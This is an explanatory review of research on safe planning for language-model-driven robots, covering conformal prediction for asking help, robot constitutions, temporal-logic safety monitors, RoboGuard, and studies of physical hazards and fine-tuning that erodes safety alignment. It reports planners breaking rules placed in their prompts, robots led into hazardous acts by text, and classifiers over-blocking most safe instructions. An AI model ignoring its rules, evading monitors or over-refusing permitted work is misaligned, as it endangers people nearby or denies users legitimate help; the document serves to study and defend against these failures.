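The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose there are nine calibration cases and the user accepts a failure rate of 20%. The model gave the right option these scores:

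0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35, 0.10

The κ values are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.90. Since ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, q̂ is the eighth value, 0.65, and an option needs a score of at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 to pass. For "place the bowl in the microwave", the model gives 0.48 to the plastic bowl, 0.40 to the metal bowl and less than 0.06 to each of the others. Two options pass, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the scores were 0.90 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl would have passed and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

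The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the nine calibration cases, its κ value is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are sorted. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, and in those cases the right option passes. In general,

P(right option is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model's scores. If the scores are poor, the threshold drops, more options pass and the robot asks more often. But the number of calibration cases limits how low a failure rate a user can request. A 5% rate needs at least 19 cases. With only nine, the formula gives the tenth of nine values as the threshold, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to ask every time.

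### Conditions of the guarantee

The 80% in the example is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected, so the true rate for any one set could be lower. With 400 cases and a target of 85%, the true rate typically falls within about two percentage points of the target. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a slightly stricter threshold, so that the true rate would meet the target with 99% probability. Labelling the cases took about an hour and a half for one-step tasks and about four hours for multi-step tasks.

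The method has to change for tasks with several steps. If a robot has an 85% chance of including the right option at each of five independent steps, it gets through all five only 44% of the time. In real tasks the steps aren't independent, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues treated the whole sequence as one case and used the lowest score that the right option received at any step. The resulting threshold applies at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole task.

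The most important condition for the guarantee is that calibration and deployment cases come from the same distribution. The text must also describe the scene correctly, the person must answer accurately, and the robot must be able to carry out the step it chooses.

Even when all of this holds, the guarantee covers only the average success rate and gives all mistakes equal weight. In an invented example, 80% of instructions are routine and the right option passes in 95% of them, while the other 20% involve a hazard and it passes in only 45% of those. The overall rate is 85%, so the robot meets its target while doing badly where mistakes do the most harm. If the robot moves to a home where half of the instructions involve a hazard, its rate falls to 70%.

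### How much help KnowNo saved

The main baseline, Simple Set, also uses the model's scores. It adds options from the highest score down until their total exceeds the target success rate. With a target of 80% and scores of 0.70 and 0.15 for the top two options, it would include both and ask a question. KnowNo, with the threshold of 0.35 from the example above, would include only the first and act. Other baselines told the model to state whether it was certain, or combined its answers to 20 different prompts.

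The first tests used a simulated arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls, following instructions that were vague about an object's name, the number of objects or the position. At a target success rate of 85%, with 200 trials for each method and setting, KnowNo came closest to the target overall. The prompt-based methods did not let the user set a success rate. The version with 20 prompts did well at some success levels but needed 20 times as much computation.

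The team then tested two physical robots, one that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's taste and a mobile one that handled objects and rubbish in an office kitchen. They tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation, so that the comparison would measure only how much help each method asked for.

| Robot and method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | How often the robot asked |
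|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Toy food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Toy food, never asking | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | 0 |

Asking for help had a large effect, and choosing the questions by conformal prediction had a moderate one. Ren and colleagues report that their method needed 10 to 24% less help than the baselines, with the 24% figure coming from certain success levels in the most ambiguous simulated setting. In the kitchen, the robot asked in 67% of tasks instead of 81%. When sorting food, it still asked at least once in 92% of trials, against 100% for Simple Set, so somebody had to be available almost every time. The designers made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so everyday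 instructions might produce fewer questions.

KnowNo assumes that the robot can do what it plans, so in the kitchen experiments it met its 85% target for plans but completed only 76% of the tasks. When the team replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, KnowNo still planned correctly 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of tasks.

### What "uncertainty alignment" means

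Ren and colleagues call their goal "uncertainty alignment", meaning that the robot succeeds at a rate the user chooses while asking for as little help as possible. This overlaps with what alignment researchers mean by "alignment", since the robot is trying to find out which bowl the person had in mind. However, the robot would also achieve uncertainty alignment if its user wanted it to do something harmful and had labelled the calibration cases accordingly.

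In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) use "uncertainty alignment" in yet another sense, to mean how closely a model's uncertainty resembles that of people answering the same questions. Across 30 language models, they generally found a weak to moderate positive correlation between the two. A model could do well on this measure and still be overconfident, if people are overconfident about the same questions.

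Alignment researchers had already studied when a machine should defer to a human. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and his advisers, the robot defers because it is uncertain what the human wants, whereas KnowNo's robot asks because an engineer set a threshold. The difference matters when the stakes are high. Suppose a step has a 90% chance of being right, which gains 10, and a 10% chance of being wrong, which loses 1,000. The expected value is 9 − 100 = −91, so the robot in the off-switch game would wait for the human. KnowNo does not consider how bad a mistake would be, and with a single option at 0.9 it would act. Later work on the game weakened the assumption that the human is fully rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with a human of limited rationality, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

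*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), from Berkeley, is closer to KnowNo in purpose. It studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and must avoid irreparable mistakes. The agent is judged by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so a 99% chance at every step gives only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps. The paper proves that, in general, an agent that rarely asks is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. When the mentor's behaviour is learnable, however, it gives an algorithm whose rate of asking falls towards zero over time while its performance approaches the mentor's.

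Their agent asks for help when its situation is too unlike those in which it has already had advice. This method needs no calibration set from the same distribution, but it assumes that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extended the result to agents that must also earn a high reward. Both papers are purely theoretical, and neither mentions KnowNo or conformal prediction in its review of earlier work.

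Robotics and alignment researchers also shared an interest in calibration. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) predates KnowNo, and its acknowledgements thank Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences. Alignment training can distort the confidence scores that KnowNo uses. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) tracked models through fine-tuning on human preferences and found that their confidence on multiple-choice questions rose whether or not their accuracy did. Moore and colleagues likewise found worse calibration after instruction training. KnowNo's guarantee still holds if the team recalibrates after such training, but less informative scores would probably make the robot ask for help more often. In Ren and colleagues' test, however, an instruction-trained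 planner asked for help just as often as the original and offered shorter lists of options.

### Who took the technique up

There is no sign that alignment researchers adopted KnowNo, but researchers working on the reliability of language models did adopt conformal prediction, mainly so that models could decline to answer. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025) describes a system that gives one answer, a set of answers or none. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also deals with abstention.

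These researchers didn't need robotics to find conformal prediction, since Ren and colleagues cite earlier work that applied it to language models answering multiple-choice questions. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) and *READY or Not* (2026), which is about deploying AI agents in companies, do cite KnowNo. Robotics therefore shares conformal prediction with research on language-model reliability, but "uncertainty alignment" is so far only a shared term between robotics and alignment research.

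### Successors without a fixed list of options

A list of five options is enough for a robot choosing between two bowls, but many instructions have more possible interpretations than a short list can hold. One solution is to have the model rate its own uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), a software agent scores each request from 0 (there is exactly one correct solution) to 1 (critical details are missing), and must ask for clarification if the score reaches a threshold. This method can be applied to any request, but a threshold on a self-reported score has no guarantee unless someone calibrates it.

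Models' self-reports may also be weak signals of when to ask for help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models that had to place pieces according to a partner's instructions. In one analysis, all three models asked more questions when their stated beliefs were more spread out, but the spread was too weak a signal to separate good moments for asking from bad ones. ASIMOV-Agentic, a later benchmark, also tests whether models ask for human help.

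Robotics researchers have given robots other ways to resolve uncertainty. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) replaces the list of options with a two-way dialogue and uses a decision tree to determine which questions are worth asking on the way to a target. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026), the robot gathers the missing information itself by exploring, updating a map and replanning. *CoFineLLM* (2025) keeps conformal prediction but fine-tunes the planner so that fewer options remain, which reduced how often the robot needed help.

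### Changed conditions and robots that can't do the task

KnowNo's main condition fails when a robot moves to a new home or keeps learning. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) and *When Environments Shift* (2026) apply more robust versions of conformal prediction to robot planning, the first while the robot's behaviour is being updated and the second when its surroundings change. For language models, *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops the fixed calibration set and instead uses partial feedback, which may come from an adversary, to keep adjusting when the system abstains.

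The other weak point is the assumption that the robot can carry out its plan, which is hard to defend for current systems. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model with no training for the task, averaged 22.48% success on 42 simulated manipulation tasks when it controlled the robot directly, compared with 19.34% for the best specially trained model in the comparison.

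*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon's Intent Lab, describes a system that samples ten possible movements from the robot's trained policy, predicts the outcome of each and has a vision-language model describe the outcomes in words. These descriptions and "none of the above" become the multiple-choice options. If only one movement passes the conformal threshold, the robot performs it. If several options pass, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the person to correct its movement by remote control, then trains on the correction.

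The team also changed how the VLM scores the options. For the instruction "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the VLM first lists the possible meanings (the left or the right hole) and their likelihoods, then scores the options under each meaning. Without this step, if all ten sampled movements go to the right-hand hole, the VLM tends to pick that option without accounting for the possibility that the person is left-handed. Prompting the VLM to reason step by step instead often led it to treat everything as ambiguous and ask questions in nearly 100% of cases.

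Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 cases, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. In 40 trials of placing a cup in one of two bins, people had to steer the robot or answer a question for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and intervened at will, and 16% when the robot asked whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. For inserting a block, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%, so the method had almost no advantage over a watching person. Each round of training changes the movements the robot proposes, so the team recalibrates after each one. The guarantee still depends on the descriptions matching what the arm would do.

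## January 2024: a robot constitution in plain English

KnowNo's robot could ask which bowl a person meant, but it had no rules for refusing a clear instruction. In January 2024, Google DeepMind described a fleet of robots that worked under a short list of such rules, written in English, which it called a "robot constitution". The term came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had used a written constitution to train a chatbot about a year earlier.

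### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmful answers. Ordinary RLHF uses tens of thousands of human labels, too many for anyone to read and summarize, and a short list of principles is easier to inspect. The team wrote 16 principles for each of two training stages and acknowledged choosing them in an ad hoc way.

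The first stage starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, so it complies with even harmful requests. In the team's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The program then prompts the model to identify what was harmful about its answer, and it writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the answer, the model strongly advises against the hacking. The program repeats this critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time. Finally, the team takes a separate model that has had only its initial training on text and fine-tunes it on the revised answers and a set of ordinary helpful ones.

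The critiques were often inaccurate, but the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. Large models did almost as well when they revised without writing a critique first.

The second stage follows RLHF but replaces the human judgments of harm with a language model's. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful prompt. A second language model receives them as options A and B, together with a principle such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The program reads the probability that this model assigns to each letter, much as KnowNo later did with a robot's options, and uses those probabilities, such as 0.8 and 0.2, as the label. The reward model is trained on these comparisons and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and training continues as in RLHF.

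Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels. It also almost never gave evasive answers. Part of this advantage may come from a change in instructions. Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer a refusal with an explanation to a canned one, but the comparison models were trained on labels from a period when workers had tended to reward evasiveness. Some models trained for too long became overly harsh, or told most people who sent a harmful prompt that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

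### How AutoRT chose its tasks

In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) instead wanted robots to collect training data in ordinary offices with few people supervising, so a program had to decide what each robot should try next. The team included Dorsa Sadigh and several people who had worked on SayCan.

Each robot had one arm, a wheeled base and a camera. It drove to a place with objects in view, where a VLM described the scene and listed five objects, such as soap and a sponge. A language model used this text and the constitution to propose a list of tasks. It then checked the list using a second prompt, which also contained the constitution. For each task, it either gave a reason for rejecting it or chose one of three ways to carry it out: a person steering by remote control, a hand-written program that could only pick things up, or RT-2. The system then chose one accepted task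 at random, the robot attempted it, and the cycle started again.

Over seven months, 53 robots in four office buildings made about 77,000 attempts, with more than 20 running at once at the peak. (Google DeepMind's announcement, *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024), gives 52 robots.) One person supervised three to five mobile robots at a time. The picking program made 95% of the attempts and succeeded in 21% of them, while RT-2 succeeded in under 5% of its 936 attempts. So the language model that applied the rules was more capable than the systems that moved the arm.

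### The rules

The constitution had three main groups of rules. The foundational rules adapt the three laws of robotics from a 1942 short story by Isaac Asimov and begin with "A robot may not injure a human being." Ahn and colleagues dropped Asimov's clause about letting a person come to harm through inaction, because their robots could do little and the team didn't want to bias them towards acting. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, because they thought people were more likely to request something that would damage the robot than the reverse.

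The safety rules exclude tasks involving living things, sharp objects and electrical equipment. One reads: "This robot shall not interact with objects that are sharp, such as a knife." The embodiment rules describe the robot's physical limits. The robot must not lift anything heavier than a book or attempt a task that needs two arms. An optional last rule contains a person's instruction, such as a request to collect gardening tasks.

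The second prompt also included worked examples, which affect what the rules mean in practice. In one, the model rejects "peel the banana" because it takes two hands. In another, it accepts pouring a kettle into a plant pot, although plants are living things, which the safety rules exclude. A language model can work with a loose rule and an example that contradicts it, but the contradiction makes it hard to say exactly what the constitution prohibits.

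### What the tests of the rules found

In a sample of 64 scenes, the language model proposed 259 tasks, and the team judged 31 of them unsafe or infeasible. The check against the constitution rejected 17 of these and, going by the paper's totals, 28 acceptable tasks as well. This raised the share of acceptable tasks from 88% to 93%. The 14 bad tasks it missed all came from prompts asking for varied tasks for a remote operator, and the operators refused to carry them out.

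Ahn and colleagues then set up five scenes containing things the robot should leave alone, including lifelike toy animals, sharp items and people. They compared three prompts for proposing tasks. One asked for harmful tasks, with examples such as "pick pen and poke person", one contained no rules, and one contained the constitution. They also ran the second check with and without the rules. The table shows how many of the remaining tasks were safe and feasible.

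| Prompt that proposed the tasks | Before the check | After a check without the rules | After a check with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for harmful tasks | 13 of 49 (27%) | 11 of 43 (26%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| No rules | 9 of 50 (18%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Constitution | 35 of 50 (70%) | 26 of 39 (67%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

The rules made a large difference at either step, and the check was almost useless without them. Even with the rules at both steps, five of the 30 accepted tasks were unsafe or infeasible. The check caught 34 of the 36 bad tasks from the harmful prompt, but only about two thirds of the bad tasks that had got past the constitution at the first step, presumably because these were less blatant.

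These are small numbers from five scenes, and the team graded written proposals rather than what the robots did. The language model also never saw the camera image, so if the VLM failed to mention a knife under a napkin, the rule about sharp objects could not help.

### Safeguards outside the language model

Ahn and colleagues write that prompting a language model does not guarantee that it will follow the prompt, so some human supervision remains necessary. They kept several measures standard in robotics labs. Each robot had an emergency stop button and paused if the force on its joints exceeded a threshold. A person had to keep every robot in sight unless barriers closed off the workspace. Staff removed objects that were unsafe for a robot to handle, even though the prompt already told the model to avoid them. Each robot also had a boundary it was not supposed to cross.

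These measures covered harms that the constitution could not prevent. The language model approved a phrase such as "pick up the cup", and a separate program moved the arm. The constitution did not affect how fast the arm swung or whether someone was standing next to it.

### Rules in the weights and rules in the prompt

Constitutional AI training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. After training, the model answers without the principles in its prompt. AutoRT's language model had no special training for its job, and its prompt included the rules every time it proposed or checked tasks.

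A lab that gets a two-armed robot can simply delete the rule about two-handed tasks from AutoRT's constitution, whereas a change to Anthropic's principles takes effect only through more training. But AutoRT's rules work only when they are in the prompt. In its test scenes, 70% of proposals were acceptable with the constitution and 18% without it. Trained behaviour stays with the model wherever someone uses it, although nobody can confirm that a rule is there by reading the weights.

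Anthropic still uses its constitution in training. The 2026 version is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, according to Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*. Before Anthropic released the document, a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite much of it, although it was not in the system prompt. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that Anthropic uses the constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses, which resembles the two stages of its 2022 method. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* acknowledges that the model's outputs may not always live up to the document.

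Ahn and colleagues credit Constitutional AI as an inspiration for writing AutoRT's principles in ordinary language and for prompting a model to judge proposals against them. Because they also measured the effect, judging proposals against written rules qualifies as a shared method. AutoRT did not adopt Constitutional AI's revisions, AI-generated preference labels or reinforcement learning. Its model accepted or rejected tasks, and nobody trained it on those decisions.

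AutoRT came closest to Constitutional AI's first stage unintentionally, when the team fine-tuned RT-1, the predecessor of RT-2, on a mixture that included AutoRT's data from tasks that had passed the rules. In principle, written rules could shape a robot model's weights this way. However, the team tested only whether RT-1 got better at picking things up from different heights, where it went from 0 to 3 successes in 24 attempts, and at wiping, where it went from 1 to 3 in 10. They did not test whether it had become more cautious.

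Robotics researchers continued to use "constitution" in AutoRT's sense. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) defines it as rules of safe behaviour "loaded as a preamble in the prompt of an AI model". Sermanet and colleagues considered AutoRT's hand-written rules too limited for rare hazards and generated theirs from data.

Alex Irpan, one of AutoRT's two corresponding authors, moved to Google DeepMind's AI safety team in July 2024 after eight years in robotics. In *Switching to AI Safety*, Irpan (2024) explains that he had always cared more about agents than robots and expected useful software agents to arrive first. He also expected other fields to start facing robotics-style problems, so some of his experience would transfer. He does not mention the robot constitution among his reasons, but he is also one of Sermanet's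 co-authors.

### The Safety Chip: translating rules into logic

Robotics researchers had their own method for handling rules in English. They translated the rules into a formal language that a program can check. Sermanet and colleagues recount that in 2009 roboticists said they could not build in Asimov's laws because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A 2014 paper described how to derive provably correct robot controllers from natural language. In September 2023, four months before AutoRT, *Plug in the Safety Chip*, by Yang, Raman and two colleagues at Brown University (2023), used a language model for the translation.

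Their formal language is linear temporal logic, which describes what must hold over a sequence of moments. In addition to "and" and "not" (¬), it has operators for time. G means "always", F means "now or at some later moment", and "p W q" means that p must hold unless and until q does. Here are three of the team's household rules, with slightly simplified formulas:

- "never pick up phone": G ¬grabbed(phone)
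- "you have to turn on coffee machine before picking up the book": ¬grabbed(book) W on(coffee machine)
- "you have to go to television if you have put book on bookshelf": G (on(book, bookshelf) → F at(television))

A person writes each rule in English, GPT-4 translates it into a formula, and an expert in the logic checks the formula. A program then joins the formulas and converts them into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Three states are enough for the coffee machine rule. The automaton starts in a waiting state. If the coffee machine comes on, the automaton moves to a state where the rule can no longer be broken. If the robot picks up the book first, the automaton moves to a violation state that it can never leave.

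Before the robot acts, a monitor predicts the state the action would lead to. In one of the team's examples, the language model planned to grab the book while the coffee machine was off. The monitor blocked the step, another prompt produced an explanation of the broken rule, and the language model made a new plan that went to the coffee machine first. Later the model tried to finish the task without visiting the television, and the monitor blocked that too, because the third rule still required the visit.

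Yang and colleagues compared this with a planner that had the same rules in its prompt, which is essentially AutoRT's approach. They ran the tests on 20 tasks in a simulated home, with one to five rules each, and two tasks on a physical Spot robot, with up to ten rules. Each figure is the share of runs that broke no rule, with the share of tasks completed in brackets.

| Planner | Simulated home, moving between rooms | Simulated home, handling objects | Spot robot |
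|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 56% (100%) | 56% (100%) | 34% (98%) |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 84% (76%) | 94% (88%) | not tested |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 100% (98%) | 100% (98%) | 100% (98%) |

The Spot planner that had the rules in its prompt broke at least one every time there were more than five. When the team gave it tasks that contradicted the rules, it tried to carry out the tasks anyway, while the Safety Chip stopped. The planner was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so these results don't show how a newer model would handle ten rules.

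The 100% figures are less impressive than they look because the monitor blocks every violation by design if the formulas are right and it knows the true state of every object. The simulator supplied that state in the first two tests, and on the Spot robot the team assumed no mistranslations or mechanical failures. The row with unchecked formulas shows that the language model's translation mistakes both let violations through and stopped the robot from completing tasks.

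Temporal logic also can't express most of AutoRT's constitution without further work. "Never pick up phone" needs only a sensor or program that can tell whether the robot is holding the phone. A rule about sharp objects needs a list of them or a detector. "A robot may not injure a human being" has no simple condition to check, because injuries can happen in countless ways. A language model can apply such a rule to a situation nobody listed, but it will sometimes get it wrong. Temporal logic and language models therefore suit different rules, and RoboGuard, a later guardrail for robots, combines them.

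Yang and colleagues hoped that expert-checked formulas could in principle meet ISO 61508, a standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, but left that outside the scope of their work. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) describes their method as compatible with the standard.

Translating rules into temporal logic without an expert remains difficult. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) still addresses this problem, and it cites a translator with conformal guarantees, which rest on the same statistics as KnowNo. A different group, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), trained a model in *LabGuard* to turn laboratory rules into monitors automatically. One rule forbids mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, and the monitor blocks a pour if the container already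 holds the other chemical. In simulated tests on rules from sources the model had not seen in training, unsafe events fell from 39.5% with an untrained translator to 23.8% with the full system. The system exactly reproduced the human annotators' condition for only 23% of the rules.

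## 2024 to 2026: why a chatbot's refusals do not make a robot safe

A robot planner built on a commercial language model inherits that model's safety training. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, reports that robots driven by such models readily rejected commands like "hit that person", although he and others have got them to do hazardous things using text alone (Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*). But most of the harm a household robot could do would come from requests that a chatbot has no reason to refuse, rather than from direct commands to hurt someone.

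### Harmless instructions and harmful acts

Barez gives the example of a robot pouring boiling water from a kettle. The tilt, the flow and the path of the arm are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, and the instruction may be the same too.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tests language models that write plans on this kind of hazard. In one task, putting a knife on a table raises a danger counter only if a child is near the table. The model gets a description of the scene, including the child, but has to infer the rule about danger. A program then checks the plan against the goal and the hidden rule and classifies it as infeasible, feasible but unsafe, or feasible and safe. A filter that read only the words "put the knife on the table" would classify the plan the same way whether or not a child was nearby.

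Safety depends on the situation for both chatbots and robots, though to different degrees. Barez calls chatbot safety "absolute" because a model should not give out a bomb recipe no matter who asks, but a chatbot does have to judge the situation when someone asks about mixing cleaning products. It gets most of its evidence from the conversation, whereas a robot has to gather it from its surroundings.

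### Can a language model recognise a physical hazard?

In *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models represent openly harmful instructions differently from instructions that sound harmless but are dangerous to carry out. They call the first kind textual jailbreaks, such as "ignite the curtain", and the second kind physical jailbreaks, such as "place a metal fork in the microwave". Alignment researchers normally use "jailbreak" for a trick that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. The fork instruction involves no trick, so the two fields are using the word differently here.

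The team tested four sizes of the open language model Qwen2.5, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and two small open models from other families, Phi-3.5-mini and SmolLM2. The models received typed instructions, with no camera images and no robot. The first test used 600 household tasks from an existing benchmark, half of them unsafe. The unsafe tasks were sorted into 113 textual and 187 physical cases using a list of 25 keywords.

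Llama Guard 3-1B, a small model that Meta trained to detect harmful text, flagged none of the 300 unsafe tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the model's categories and household hazards. When they asked the Qwen2.5 models directly whether each task was safe, the largest of the four caught 95.7% of the physical hazards but also rejected 37.0% of the safe tasks.

They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its answer. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, a probe trained on safe tasks and textual cases caught 89% of other textual cases but only 20% of physical ones. In the larger models, it caught about 32% of physical ones. A probe trained on both kinds caught 79 to 82% of physical hazards but also rejected 12 to 14% of safe tasks. So whatever the models had learned about harmful wording mostly did not extend to harmful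 physical results.

Wang and colleagues report that a classifier that only counted words reached 79.8% accuracy on this benchmark, so the wording often revealed whether an instruction was safe. They therefore built a controlled set from 48 objects and 38 places, in which an instruction is unsafe only if a property of the object and a property of the place combine to cause harm. Every object and every place appears in both safe and unsafe instructions, and word counts did no better than chance. The table gives results for 2,000 instructions from this set. Balanced accuracy averages the share of unsafe instructions caught and the share of safe ones allowed, so guessing scores 0.5.

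| Method | Unsafe instructions missed | Safe instructions blocked | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-3B | 31.0% | 34.9% | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5-72B asked directly | 6.5% | 78.6% | 0.575 |
| Qwen3Guard (text guard model) | 72.3% | 28.0% | 0.499 |
| Granite Guardian (text guard model) | 8.9% | 84.3% | 0.534 |

The probe did best, but it isn't accurate enough to use alone. If these rates held in a home where 50 of 1,000 instructions were hazardous, it would catch about 35 of the 50 and block about 330 of the 950 safe ones. The 72-billion-parameter model would catch 47 hazardous instructions and block nearly 750 safe ones.

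The Qwen2.5 models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single word, safe or unsafe. A newer model that reasons before answering might do much better. The study tested whether models could classify instructions, not whether a planner would refuse them. The controlled set is also easier than real life in one respect, because each instruction names both the object and the place. In the knife example, the instruction doesn't mention the child, so no classifier that reads only the instruction could detect the danger.

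### Fine-tuning after safety training

Developers usually fine-tune a VLM into a VLA after the VLM's original developer has finished its safety training. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) studied how later fine-tuning can affect that safety training, using Google's Gemma3-4B. They used no robot or robot data.

Researchers created about 1,800 examples, each with a face photograph, a question and an answer full of racial stereotypes, and fine-tuned a vision-language model on 1,500 of them. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and a setting called the rank determines how many. They tested the model on subjects unrelated to faces or race, with 150 text prompts and 250 questions about everyday images. The model answered each question three times, another model scored the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100,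 and the researchers used the worst of the three scores.

On the image questions, the original model scored 1.37 and the fine-tuned model scored 70.71. The fine-tuned model scored 41.19 on the text prompts. The gap between images and text was wider at the lowest rank, where the fine-tuned model scored 39.12 on images and 1.19 on text. A developer who ran only the text test on that model would have found almost nothing wrong. This matters for robots because they act on images.

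Gulati and Raval tried two fixes. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 harmless examples from another subject lowered the image score from 70.71 to 40.79. Steering lowered it to 50.36 at best, and stronger steering at one of the model's layers undid most of the improvement.

They also report that a model trained on a mixture with only 10% harmful data scored 39.12 on images. They give the same score and margin of error for the lowest-rank model trained entirely on harmful data. One of the two results may be a mistake, so the 10% result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

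The study is indirect evidence about robots. It covers one small model and one round of fine-tuning on deliberately offensive data, which demonstrations of a robot clearing a table do not contain. Earlier research that Gulati and Raval cite is more relevant to robots because it found that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a language model's safety training. Fine-tuning for movement also causes a simpler problem. A model like RT-2 can output only movement tokens during a task, so it cannot refuse in words even if its safety training is intact.

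### "Beyond alignment"

In *Beyond alignment*, published in *Science Robotics*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) make the general argument that robot foundation models need a different kind of safeguard. The nine researchers include George Pappas, Vijay Kumar and Hamed Hassani, who are engineering professors at the University of Pennsylvania, J. Zico Kolter, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon, and Barez, who leads technical AI governance research at Oxford. Their funders included DARPA and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization that supports AI safety research.

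In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the group argues that alignment research has concentrated on chatbots and taught them to refuse requests that are harmful almost everywhere. A robot has to notice when an ordinary request becomes dangerous "because of what's in the room", as Pappas puts it. Traditional robot safety doesn't solve this either. Robey says robots could once shut down at predefined limits because engineers could anticipate most of the risks, but they can't do that for a machine that takes open-ended instructions.

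The group recommends that developers give the model explicit written rules, or a constitution, in its system prompt. It also recommends putting checks at several stages, so that one failure doesn't compromise the whole system, and including safety information in the training data.

The paper proposes going beyond refusal training, but despite its title, the proposal is still alignment in the sense used here, since a robot that understands when not to pour is doing what people want. Rules in a prompt and safety data in training are also familiar alignment methods. The checks at several stages owe more to robotics, where engineers rarely trust a single controller.

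Barez's own essay is stricter. He wants safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that an arm cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. These would prevent many of the worst injuries. But a fixed zone around a person would also stop a robot from handing them a cup, and it would do nothing about a soft toy on a hot stove in an empty kitchen. To tell these cases apart, a safeguard has to interpret the scene, which in practice requires another AI model.

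### RoboGuard: rules that depend on the scene

RoboGuard, a guardrail that Ravichandran, Robey and others developed in 2025, uses a second language model and limits what that model can do. It builds on the same logic as the Safety Chip, but the Safety Chip needed a person to write down every rule about every object, while RoboGuard derives specific rules for each place from a few general ones.

Suppose a robot works in an office building under the general rule "do not enter hazardous areas". Its map lists the rooms, how they connect and what the robot has seen in each, including a chemical spill in the storeroom. Someone asks it to check the storeroom and then go to the loading dock.

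First, RoboGuard gives the general rules and the map to a language model that it treats as trusted. This model never receives the user's request, so a manipulated request can't influence it. It reasons step by step about which rules matter in the robot's current setting and writes formulas in temporal logic. For the spill, it would write G ¬at(storeroom), which means the robot must never be in the storeroom.

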